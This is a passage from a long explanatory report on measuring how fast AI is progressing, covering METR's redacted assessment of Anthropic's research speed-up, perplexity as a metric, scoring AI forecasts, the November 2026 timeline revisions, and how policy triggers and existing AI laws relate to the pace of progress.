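| 1.5 | 1.5 | the same | steady exponential |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 17% shorter than the last | superexponential |

AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without starting a runaway loop. The need for experiment compute makes a runaway harder. If compute stays fixed and matters as much as labour, AI has to multiply labour by 3.2 to multiply research effort by 1.8. Growth in compute and hiring would make a runaway easier.

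A single ratio of 1.9 doesn't show whether the pace is still changing, so it can't show which row is right. METR reports that AI's share of the acceleration has grown over time, which fits a loop. It also saw no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and METR says it isn't confident in its current view. Outsiders can't examine the analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it.

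### What outsiders can verify

Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe.

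METR is harder to trust here because the hidden evidence doesn't point clearly one way. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Members of METR's team disagreed with each other. Another competent team might have settled on 1.4 after reading the same records.

METR's independence also has limits, most of which it disclosed itself. It takes no payment from AI companies but uses free computing credits from them. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Because it works by invitation, it can check only what the company continues to allow. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides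 its compute between safety and making models more capable.

Even with limited access, METR noticed the miscounted survey answer and the gap between the public and private versions of the August report, neither of which readers could have found. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had let METR compare redacted and unredacted drafts. That review covered one document and its supporting material, while the 2026 assessment drew on records from across the company.

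| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on itself | whether its figures agree with each other and with its released models | the data, the definitions and the choice of what to publish |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | the evaluators' stated reasoning and how much the company redacted | the evaluators' reading of the hidden evidence |
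| Company shares its raw data | the calculation, under other assumptions | that the data are accurate and complete |
| Company publishes pretraining perplexity | the trend, and possibly the scores of released models | the scores of unreleased models |

Raw data let outsiders reach their own conclusions, as Naam did with OpenAI's monthly success rates. He could not do the same for Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. Nobody outside OpenAI, however, has confirmed how the company estimated the length of each task or decided what counted as a success.

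Sam McCandlish argues that a full account would give Anthropic's competitors a roadmap. His argument deserves weight, because if the danger comes from AI progressing too fast, publishing the proof could make the danger worse. But he also admits that the information is commercially sensitive, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety and how much was for commercial reasons.

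The argument is much stronger for methods than for totals. A competitor can copy a new training technique from a description of it. A competitor who sees a yearly growth rate for staff or algorithmic efficiency learns that faster progress is possible, which was already clear from METR's headline, but not how to achieve it. Anthropic could also let a second team read the full report, or publish the figures a year late, when they would be less useful to competitors. Zvi wants members of Congress to see the unredacted version.

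In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons and would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. He thinks METR's work illustrates why embedded evaluators are a good idea, and Anthropic has separately promised to admit them. Permanent evaluators could watch a trend develop and notice if the company changed how it measured something. But readers would have to trust them in the same way unless they also gained the right to publish figures.

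### Perplexity as a measure of pace

In November 2026, Zvi reports, OpenAI proposed measuring the industry's pace by pretraining perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. If it gave the tokens that really followed the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

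perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as for a uniform guess among eight options.

This measure avoids several problems with time horizons and benchmark indexes. Nobody has to time people on month-long tasks or write harder questions every few months. Small improvements show up immediately, whereas a benchmark score changes only when a model gets another question right. Developers already track prediction error during training. Publishing one number per model would also reveal little about how a company achieved it, so there is little reason to redact it.

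However, companies would have to agree on the text and the unit for their numbers to be comparable. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has a perplexity of about 18. Measuring the error per character would remove this discrepancy. The companies would also need fresh text that none of their models had seen in training, and someone independent to run the test on unreleased models.

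Some text is impossible to predict, such as the name of a character who hasn't appeared yet, so perplexity has a floor. The curve will flatten as models approach that floor, even if their abilities keep improving quickly. Converting perplexity into something people care about, such as the length of task a model can complete, would require the kind of measurement that perplexity was supposed to replace.

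Pretraining perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Companies could slow down on the agreed measure and put their effort into reinforcement learning instead. The industry would then appear to be slowing down while its models improved as fast as before.

Perplexity would be most useful alongside the compute used to train each model, because a larger training run lowers perplexity even if researchers have discovered nothing new. With both figures, outsiders could calculate how much better a company's models predict text with the same compute, and whether that improvement is speeding up. This would be a public estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining, part of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

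## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence inside the laboratories, but they can check how well people who believe in a trendline have predicted with it. A forecast with a date and a number is the fairest test, because the forecaster can't switch to a different curve after seeing the result. Someone who expects a plateau and someone who expects a take-off can also answer the same question and get their scores on the same day.

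Many claims about AI are too vague to score. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better if it were more precise and included intermediate predictions. Without intermediate predictions, nobody can tell a year beforehand whether the forecast is on track.

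### How to score a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the forecast was neither simply right nor simply wrong. Scoring rules grade the probability instead. Let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two standard rules are

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

logarithmic score = −ln *p* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

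Lower scores are better under both rules, and both are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest there.

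A rule that measured only the distance between *p* and *o* would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed an event had a 70% chance of happening would expect a score of 0.42 for forecasting 70% and a better (lower) score of 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The table scores each number as if it were one person's forecast.

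| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Coin toss, 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The Brier score hardly separates the two groups, because both gave the outcome a probability far below 100%. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly, because it depends on the ratio of their probabilities. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters', so the result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. A long run of surprises in the same direction would show that superforecasters are bad at predicting AI, but one surprise doesn't, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries.

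### How little one year can settle

The same arithmetic shows how far a year of results should move someone who is unsure which trendline is real. As an illustration, suppose an analyst starts with even odds between a doubling every seven months and a doubling every four. Over a year these predict 1.7 and 3 doublings. Noise could make the observed number miss either prediction by a standard deviation of 1. The year then brings 2.8 doublings. With bell-shaped errors, the evidence favours the faster path by a factor of

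exp(((2.8 − 1.7)² − (2.8 − 3)²) / 2) ≈ 1.8

The probability of the faster path rises from 50% to 1.8/2.8, or about 64%.

That is a small change for a result almost exactly on the four-month path. The two predictions are only 1.3 doublings apart, so a year of slower progress with some luck would often produce a similar result. If the second year's result were also on the four-month path, and the measurement error stayed at one doubling, that path's weight would reach 91%, because the gap between the predictions would have doubled. Adding a third candidate, a three-month doubling time with the same starting weight, leaves the four-month path at only 49% after the first year.

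A single result also leaves analysts with different starting beliefs in disagreement, even if they update correctly. One who began at 20% for the faster path ends at 31%, and one who began at 80% ends at 88%.

More data can leave a forecaster less sure about a date. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of results would narrow the uncertainty about when AI will automate coding. The project answered that the uncertainty should shrink on average but "could easily go up". If progress is slower than expected, the likely dates move later and spread over more years.

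### Panels that expected less

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists predicted what the longest 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam later read the chart as showing 4 hours, which is above all three medians.

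In an illustrative calculation, going from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to 3.4 hours at the end of December 2026 requires a doubling every 7.1 months. The median expert's forecast therefore almost exactly matched the old trend, two years after progress seems to have sped up. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours was 2030, which implies even slower growth. Doubling every seven months from their own figure of 3.4 hours would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

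Earlier forecasts of test scores had missed by more. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and later graded his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He says he was more bullish than most, yet he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best model reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the test after the 40% score, which may explain part of the later rise. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025.

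Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace of the previous year would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small. On the S-shaped curve used in item response theory, that rise takes nearly as much added ability as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as one from 10% to 12%.

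Research mathematics produced the largest error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated it, and doing so could take years, so a careful scorer would leave the question open.

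Forecasters made much smaller errors about AI's effects in the world. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. A forecaster who read the benchmark results correctly but assumed the economy would change just as fast would have overestimated the economic effects.

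### Two forecasters who changed their minds

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which meant that more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year had already happened. About a month after making her forecasts, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the ones for software were much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

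This was a drastic change, because her January forecast, if we treat it as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, gave only about a 1% chance to anything above 100 hours. METR's November update put the newest models at around a working week, or 40 hours. That was the 80th percentile of her January forecast, so her median was too low. But at a doubling every 3.6 months, getting from 40 to 100 hours takes almost five months, so her February guess may turn out too high.

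Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, first moved his forecast later. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut this to about 15%. He had thought it plausible that 50% horizons would reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump and expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years.

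Extending his 170-day doubling time from GPT-5 to November 2026 gives a horizon of about 16 hours on METR's original tasks, or 24 on the January ones. METR reported about 40 hours on its newest set. In spring 2026 he reversed course. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, or perhaps 26% on a stricter definition. He said he had underestimated horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, and he now thought they were about 20 times as long. His forecast of how much AI would speed up progress in 2026, which Zvi gives as 1.15 to 1.3 times, was still well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

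A forecaster can reverse direction without being at fault, since anyone who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more worrying, because they suggest that the forecaster gives new evidence too little weight. Zvi makes this complaint about the shorter timelines of November 2026. He thinks people should have adopted many of them months earlier.

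### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario with dated events and numbers, so readers can check it as they go, but it is harder to score than a set of probabilities. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved later, though the team still thought the scenario's date was close to the most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes before its median. The team therefore thought events would probably run behind the scenario, so a modest delay doesn't count against them.

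An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the predictions for mid-2025 were about one month late and noted that these were the easiest to verify. The AI 2027 project's own later grading found that AI was progressing at 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year in the scenario takes about 18 months. But Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what was predicted.

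| What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Events of mid-2025 | about a month late |
| Overall pace | 65% of the scenario's, later 70–90% |
| AI's speed-up of AI research, earlier grading | 17% of the predicted value |
| AI's speed-up of AI research, November 2026 | five months ahead, if METR is right |
| $38 billion annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | about $65 billion at Anthropic |
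| Software tasks of several months by late 2026 | about a working week on METR's tasks |

Forecasts of benchmark scores were not consistently more or less accurate than forecasts of real-world effects. Revenue beat the prediction, while task length, which is measured on a benchmark, fell at least two doublings short. The research speed-up was the scenario's worst miss in the first grading but was ahead of the scenario in the later one. Some of that change must be real, since Anthropic's measured progress did quicken. But the two grades use different estimates of the speed-up, which nobody can measure well.

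Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. He thinks AI company leaders also did well, if their six-month predictions are given 6 to 18 months to come true.

### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching that point by the end of 2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

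Their main reason is METR's estimate, from which they calculate that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. They then extrapolate in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the models' "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
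| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Four of the five methods give dates in 2027, but they aren't independent. The last method starts from METR's estimate, the second relies on staff reports that METR considers very weak evidence, and most of the data come from one company. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, the model's date moved later.

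The last method also relies on runs from an extreme part of the model that no earlier result had tested, since even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Selecting only those runs also treats METR's uncertain estimate as a fact. For example, if the chance of such a speed-up was 4% before METR's report, and the report is five times as likely with the speed-up as without it, the probability rises only to 17%. To raise it to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it.

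The forecasters concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable after such a large surprise. Their preliminary analysis of the cause reached no firm answer. They published quickly because of the urgency and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

Readers can't check the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is alarmed by the findings, agrees that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

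### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Some who take the new evidence seriously still expect later dates. Zvi gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a chance of under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that others treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters give 2047. These answers predate METR's report.

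Others doubt that AI's skill at tests will carry over to real work. An expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027*, and that the "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay complete social change. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted. It cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described the bottleneck for coding agents as "Actually making it work."

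Naam wants forecasters to become "AI empiricists" now that companies publish data on real use. In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated a much smaller gap between benchmark results and real use than Naam does. He thought time horizons were only two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, and that the gap wasn't growing rapidly.

A dated forecast could settle much of this dispute. Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks at 16 minutes in October 2026. If that horizon doubles every 19 months, the slowest pace that OpenAI's published success rates suggested, it will be about 25 minutes a year later. If it follows METR's latest trend, it will be about 2 hours 40 minutes. Those predictions are far enough apart for one year of good data to distinguish them, provided OpenAI keeps measuring the same way.

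### Where forecasting questions fall short

Saturated tests can't show whether forecasts about rapid progress were right. METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 contains Cotra's whole forecast range of 15 to 40 hours, so that measurement couldn't test her forecast. Models have nearly solved FrontierMath, so forecasts of slightly stronger and vastly stronger AI would now get the same score on it. The tasks can also change between the forecast and the result. A panelist who answered in April 2026 had METR's January tasks in mind, but METR introduced a new set in November.

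Many forecasters also rely on the same chart, METR's time horizons. The LEAP question, Cotra's prediction and Greenblatt's revision all refer to it, as did the first AI Futures Model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would show that AI can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Cotra suspects that the measure will break down, because people usually split a year-long project into shorter jobs. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any length, and its measured horizon would rise much faster than its ability.

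Shared evidence makes a large panel less informative than it looks. If *n* forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasters is about as accurate as that of two independent ones. Mother Jones describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world, and mentions that Cotra and Paul Christiano are married. Among LEAP's experts, by contrast, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between people accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. Reporting only the median hides that disagreement.

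Few long-range questions have been resolved, and each will provide little evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose one person gives full automation of AI research by 2029 a 15% chance and another gives it 30%. The result would favour the second person by 2 to 1 if it happens, but the first by only 1.2 to 1 if it doesn't. Some questions may never be resolved. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters for predictions that depended on hypothetical developments, which can be scored only if those developments occur.

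Forecasts of "general AI" also refer to different things.

| Milestone | Test | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI research parity | A company would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020 | Greenblatt, spring 2026: median early 2031 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best humans without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026: likely in 2027 |
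| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project, November 2026: 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP's AGI | A product beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | median expert, spring 2026: 2050, if before 2100 |

Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The third milestone requires at least as much ability as LEAP's, although LEAP adds conditions on price and availability. People who expect the third milestone within about a year must therefore disagree about AI itself with people who expect LEAP's in about 24 years.

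LEAP's AGI question resolves when more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists. This avoids disputes over the exact definition, but it turns the question into a forecast of opinion. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, told the Irish Examiner that the term AGI means less now that systems are already quite general. The panel's standard could therefore shift before the vote. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers noticed a problem with a question about how panelists would later judge the pace of progress. A forecast that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid doesn't mean that rapid progress has a 25% chance.

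## Making policy before the trend is known

Governments have to set AI policy before forecasters agree on which trendline progress is following. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Evidence about risks takes even longer to arrive, because people have to use a system before anyone can study its effects on society, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. These delays create the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

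Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes the same problem. It is hard to regulate risks that don't exist yet, but by the time people understand them rigorously, the risk of catastrophe may already be too high. He doesn't claim to have a solution, but he advises people to stop assuming that AI has stable, well-understood limits.

### False alarms and misses

A government can make two mistakes. It can act against an acceleration that isn't happening (a false alarm), or fail to act against one that is (a miss). Let *p* be the probability that AI is on the dangerous path, *F* the cost of acting needlessly, and *M* the net harm that acting would prevent if the danger is real. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

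*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the government should act when the probability that action is needed is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as harmful, it should act above about 9%. Two people who agree about the trendline can therefore disagree about policy because they weigh the two errors differently.

The answer also depends on the measure. Making a company publish a growth rate takes some staff time and gives up some secrecy, while halting its research is a much heavier burden and delays any benefits. A 20% chance of danger could justify the disclosure but not the halt. But a light burden doesn't automatically make a measure worthwhile, because *M* includes only the harm that this measure would prevent, and disclosure alone may prevent little.

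A government can also fund a study to get better evidence before it decides. Suppose the chance of a dangerous acceleration is 30%, a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.7 from acting now and 1.2 from never acting. A study that catches 80% of real accelerations and raises a false alarm 10% of the time would reduce the expected loss to 0.31, plus the harm done while the government waits for the result. Waiting is better than acting now only if the delay lets through less than about 40% of the harm that immediate action would prevent.

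The study is worthless if no result would change the decision. In this example, a negative result lowers the chance of danger from 30% to about 9%, which is below the 20% at which this government should act, so it would hold off. If a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act at anything above 5%. It would then act even after a negative result, so it would have no reason to wait for the study.

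Some questions about the trendline take longer to answer than most decisions can be delayed. Telling a four-month doubling time from a three-month one takes about 16 months, and in that time the horizon grows at least 16-fold. Telling a plateau from a four-month doubling time takes about half as long, and the answer matters more because a plateau would make many measures unnecessary.

### How to set a trigger

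A government or company can set a trigger, a measured value at which a stated action must follow, instead of choosing between acting now and waiting. Companies that promise safeguards in this form call them if-then commitments. The parties agree on the response in advance, so they don't have to negotiate it during an emergency.

Policymakers first have to choose an indicator and define it exactly. A rule that applied to "models with a time horizon above three hours" would have been ambiguous for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was below three hours on METR's original tasks and above it on the January 2026 tasks. The rule would need to specify the version of the tasks, the success rate, and what happens when METR replaces the tasks.

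The next step is to choose the action, because the action determines how much time the government needs. A useful trigger specifies who must do what, by when, and what would allow them to stop, because an instruction to "review the situation" protects nobody.

The value then follows by working backwards. If the action must be in place when the horizon reaches *H*, and measuring and responding take *L* months in total, the action must start at

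trigger = *H* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months. Suppose a government wants protection in place before models can do tasks of 160 hours, about a working month. It needs 3 months to measure a new model and 6 to respond, so *L* is 9. The table shows the illustrative trigger for this case, and for a much shorter and a much longer lag.

| Total lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
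|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 hours | 95 hours | 80 hours |
| 9 months | 66 hours | 34 hours | 20 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours | 38 minutes |

The safe trigger depends on the doubling time, which nobody knows for certain. METR's newest results put the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours. With a nine-month lag, a government still has time to act before models reach 160 hours if the old seven-month doubling time holds, but it should already have acted if the doubling time is four months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach 160 hours in about seven months, so a government that started now would be nearly two months late.

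The two ways of setting the trigger for the wrong trend have unequal results. If the government chooses 20 hours but the horizon really doubles every seven months, its measures are in place a year early. If it chooses 66 hours but the horizon doubles every three months, they are in place five months late, when models can already do tasks of about 525 hours. Whether a year of unnecessary rules is worse than five months without protection depends on *F* and *M* and cannot be determined by measuring the trend.

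The trigger also needs a margin for error. METR's estimates can easily be half the true value, and allowing for that halves the trigger, from 34 hours to 17 on the four-month path. If companies use new models internally for three months before anyone outside measures them, *L* rises to 12 months and the trigger falls to 20 hours even without the margin. Lowering the trigger for either reason makes a false alarm more likely.

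Shortening the lag helps more than refining the forecast. With a lag of 24 months, the right trigger is 24 times as high on the slowest path as on the fastest. With a lag of 3 months, it is only 1.5 times as high, so being wrong about the trend matters much less. A legislature can't pass a law in three months, but it can pass one in advance that takes effect when a regulator confirms that a model has reached the trigger.

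### What existing rules measure

Very few rules work like this. The table compares the main ones.

| Rule | What it measures | Who measures, and how often | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | training compute | the developer, for each model | tests, risk reduction, incident reports | in force |
| OpenAI's Critical level | ability to carry out cyberattacks | OpenAI, for its leading models | stronger safeguards, restricted access | reached by GPT-6 Astra |
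| Anthropic's research threshold | whether AI progress has doubled in pace | Anthropic, in risk reports and system cards | the company's own safeguards | promise to pause weakened in February |
| Illinois SB 315 | safety practices | an independent auditor, yearly | an audit, plus incident reports | starts 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | training compute, revenue, incidents | the developer, quarterly and after incidents | reports to the state, fines for violations | starts 1 January 2027 |
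| White House accord | whether internal controls work | the company and an auditor it hires | review by a committee of the board | first deadline 31 December |

Only Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of progress. The others depend on the size of a training run, the ability of one model, a company's procedures or an accident. A sudden acceleration would not by itself trigger any of those thresholds.

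The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators like to use compute because developers can calculate it before training starts. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If they reduce it threefold a year, after two years a developer can match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the compute and escape the presumption. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count. The European Commission can lower the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, but it first has to notice that the threshold is missing capable models. The Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to a commentary on Bengio and colleagues.

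Company thresholds are closer to what people worry about, but each company judges whether it has crossed its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later and limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI chose what crossing the threshold would lead to, and could revise it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had revised its own policy by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Six months later, Anthropic's public risk report put its research speed-up at "less than 2", just below the threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before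 it releases a model.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which could give officials some view of unreleased systems. Under current guidance, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the state can learn of something that happened at the start of a quarter four months later. At the recent pace, the horizon doubles in that time.

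Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and that the reports are exempt from the public-records law. A report triggered by such an incident comes too late to warn of an acceleration. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annualised revenue of $65 billion takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes.

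The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could matter more than the fines because the state would no longer depend entirely on what developers tell it.

Illinois relies on independent audits, which *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes as annual reviews of safety practices. Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* lists them alongside incident reports, which are due within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. An auditor can find out whether a company keeps its promises, but if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between audits.

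The White House accord of September 2026 also involves auditors, but doesn't make them a legal duty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies' internal controls are supposed to monitor what their models can do. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* relays doubts that the government could independently verify the companies' safety claims. The accord leaves room for a later law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line that it "may make sense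 to codify these steps" over time.

No comprehensive federal law exists, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirmed in October. Congress could also override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors now wants it to leave stricter state laws in place.

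### Slowing down until measurement catches up

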